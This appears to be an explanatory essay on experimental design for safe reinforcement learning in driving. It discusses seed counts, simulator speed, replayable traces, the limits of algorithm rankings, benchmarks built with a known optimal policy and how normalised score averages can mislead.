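The invented study takes 570 training runs: 300 for tuning, 140 for the final policies on the merging road and 130 for those at the junctions. If each run takes ten hours on one graphics processor, running them one after another would take about 238 days. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) observed in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that the growing scale of experiments often conflicts with the need for statistical evidence. Researchers have used some of the gains from faster hardware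 for larger tasks instead of more repetitions.

A faster simulator can change this. CRAX's evaluation took two weeks on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor, and Tomilin and colleagues estimated that it would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium. That estimate may be low, because CRAX's peak speed was 25 to 180 times higher, depending on the task, and 25 times two weeks is already about a year. The evaluation covered eight algorithms, 24 task levels and ten seeds, which makes 1,920 runs at about ten and a half minutes each. Comparing a new method with PPO-Lagrangian on three tasks with ten seeds would take 60 runs, or less than half a day on CRAX and more than 11 days at the estimated Safety-Gymnasium speed. But CRAX has no driving tasks, so it doesn't help a team that needs CARLA.

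A small laboratory can drop the second environment, two of the three limits and most of the tuning. With six settings per method instead of 20, tuning takes 90 runs. The laboratory then needs ten seeds each for A, B and PPO-Lagrangian at the 5% limit, and could use three each for PPO and one fixed penalty. It should keep the ten extra runs of A at 3%, because they are the quickest way to find out whether B is just more cautious. The total is 136 runs, or about eight weeks on the same processor. The laboratory could then claim at most that B crashed less than A on this road, at this limit, after light tuning.

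Several of the other safeguards add almost no work. The rule-based driver needs no training, and separate test routes take no longer to drive than familiar ones. Cutting the main comparison from ten seeds to three would save only 14 runs across A and B, and three seeds would probably be too few to support the main result.

Laboratories could also reuse each other's baselines. *Reliable validation of Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Müller-Brockhausen, Plaat and Preuss, 2022) proposed publishing "minimal traces", which contain an episode's starting configuration and the list of actions. Anyone with the same simulator can then replay the episode without retraining the policy. For a million steps of the Atari game Pong, this reduced the stored data from about 94 gigabytes to 8 megabytes, and replaying took 6% of the training time. Safety researchers could also use traces to score the same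 episodes with a different cost function or work out the distance driven.

The method works only if the simulator gives the same result every time. In a test with a two-legged robot, 5 of 100 replays differed because of rounding errors. A trace also can't show how a policy would have behaved if it had trained with a different cost limit.

### The case against ranking algorithms

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, doubt that researchers can run enough trials to rank algorithms reliably. To closely approximate each algorithm's true performance, they ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small problems, such as grid worlds and balancing a pole. They then drew small samples from these runs, treated each sample as a separate study, and counted how often its confidence intervals were wrong.

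One paper advises against relying on bootstrap intervals for a general benchmark with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and environment. Even with 100 seeds, the intervals were at least about 0.15 wide, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds unless one was far ahead.

This is compatible with the CRAX seed study, which found little benefit beyond five seeds on most tasks, because the two studies had different aims. CRAX measured how precisely one can estimate a single algorithm's score on a single task, while Jordan and colleagues wanted to rank eight algorithms across all environments together. Their intervals also had to allow for 8 × 14 = 112 combinations. If scores follow a normal distribution, this correction alone roughly triples the number of seeds needed. A single planned comparison on one road takes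 much less compute than showing that an algorithm is the best across a whole suite.

Their second objection is that a ranking doesn't explain why an algorithm did well. Of 144 empirical papers on reinforcement learning at NeurIPS 2022, 91% compared performance, but only 35% included an experiment designed to show how an algorithm works. They propose making such experiments, which they call scientific testing, a primary method. Researchers would then use benchmarks to check that an idea still works outside controlled conditions.

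One of their own tests, in a grid of four rooms, compared an agent that received a bonus for unfamiliar actions with one that started its episodes in rarely visited places. The second agent spent more time in the far room at both bonus sizes tested, but a comparison of returns alone could have favoured either method, depending on the bonus size.

Tetteh and Fleming ran this kind of test for safe driving when they replaced their confidence weight with a fixed number. For algorithms A and B, the team could stage 200 identical cut-ins and measure how early each car brakes. The results might explain B's lower crash rate, but they couldn't replace the crash rate as a measure of safety, because a car that brakes early may get hit from behind. Anyone deciding whether to use a policy still needs to know how often it crashes, so the argument is stronger against league tables than against measuring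 safety.

### Tasks with a known best policy

The best possible score is also unknown for most benchmarks. If policy A earns 80 and policy B earns 77, both might be close to the best possible score or far below it. Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, avoid this problem by choosing the best achievable score first and then constructing a task that has it.

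A one-dimensional case shows how this works. Let s be a car's distance from the centre of its lane and a its steering correction. The car receives a penalty of 0.5s² + a² at each step, which is a negative reward and not a safety cost. We want the smallest possible total penalty from any position to be s². If steering moves the car by exactly a, the remaining unknown is f(s), where the car would end up without steering. The general formula for quadratic tasks becomes:

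f(s)² · H = (P − Q)s², where H = 1/(1/P + 1/R)

P = 1 is the coefficient of the total we want, Q = 0.5 is the weight on distance, and R = 1 is the weight on steering. This gives H = 0.5 and f(s)² = s², so we can choose f(s) = s. The car moves to s + a with steering and stays where it is without it.

We can check the result by choosing the action a that minimises the current penalty plus the smallest total from the next position, 0.5s² + a² + (s + a)². The minimum is at a = −s/2, which gives 0.5s² + 0.25s² + 0.25s² = s², as intended. The best policy therefore halves the distance at every step.

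If the car starts one metre off centre, an algorithm that corrects 40% of the distance each time has a total penalty of 1.03, and one that corrects all of it at once has a total penalty of 1.5. An ordinary benchmark would show only that the first is better. Here we also know that the first is within about 3% of the best possible result, while the second is 50% worse.

Ouerdane and colleagues built much harder tasks, including robot arms and vehicles with delayed controls, and compared five standard algorithms on them. The ranking depended on the task. TD3, an off-policy method, came closest to the optimum on arms with random starting positions, and PPO came closest on arms with fixed starting positions and on the vehicles. On another set of tasks, where the best policy changes abruptly between neighbouring positions, PPO did much worse than SAC.

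The construction can also separate poor learning from missing information. If a car can't see around a lorry, some of its losses are unavoidable. For tasks with hidden information, the framework can specify the best policy that uses only what the agent has observed. Researchers can then compare the agent with that policy instead of with a driver who sees everything.

But the known optimum is for one combined objective, with no separate cost limit. In the lane example, add a safety cost of 1 for each step the car spends more than 0.3 metres from the centre, including the first:

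| Correction per step | Total penalty | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.03 | 3 |
| 50% (the certified optimum) | 1.00 | 2 |
| 100% | 1.50 | 1 |

With a cost limit of 1, the certified policy fails and the policy with the largest penalty passes. With a limit of 2, the certified policy passes and is also the best safe policy, because no other policy has a lower penalty. These tasks can therefore identify the best constrained policy only if the known optimum already meets the limit, in which case the limit doesn't bind. They are still useful for checking whether an algorithm fails because it learns badly. Ouerdane and colleagues themselves say that good results on constructed tasks do not indicate readiness for deployment.

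### One standard suite or several

If every paper used the same benchmark suite, cost function and cost limit, readers could compare results directly and spot a badly tuned baseline. Safety Gym came close to providing this. But researchers might then select methods that fit that suite's definition of safety. An algorithm that works well when allowed 25 unsafe steps per episode may be of little use where a single collision ends the trip.

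Heavy use of one suite also makes the top result more likely to be partly luck. Suppose 100 groups test equally good algorithms and each measured collision rate has a standard error of one percentage point. The best of the 100 will look about 2.5 points safer than it is. Retesting with new seeds and scenarios would reveal this error, but a fixed leaderboard would keep the lucky result at the top.

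Adding environments can make rankings steadier, and in the 2024 experiments it reduced the uncertainty about which algorithm was best overall. But an average over environments depends on how researchers scale and weight the scores. In 2020, Jordan and colleagues pointed out that dividing scores by a baseline's score and then averaging can produce almost any order. For example, if algorithm A has returns of 20 and 40 in two environments and algorithm B has 30 in both, their raw averages are equal, but B ranks higher when the scores are divided by A's before averaging.

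| Baseline | Baseline's returns | A's average ratio | B's average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20 and 40 | 1.00 | 1.125 |
| TRPO | 40 and 20 | 1.25 | 1.125 |

B wins if the paper divides by PPO's returns, but A wins if it divides by TRPO's. Many slight variants of one task can also dominate an average. Safety Gym's 18 constrained environments use the same obstacles and kind of cost, so they are weaker evidence of breadth than 18 unrelated tasks would be.

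A reasonable compromise is to use a small shared core of environments plus at least one that defines safety differently. A paper could run Point Goal with a limit of 25, where readers could spot a weak baseline by comparing it with published results, and then a driving task in which any collision ends the episode. It should report the two results separately, because in an average, good results on Point Goal could hide frequent crashes in the driving task.
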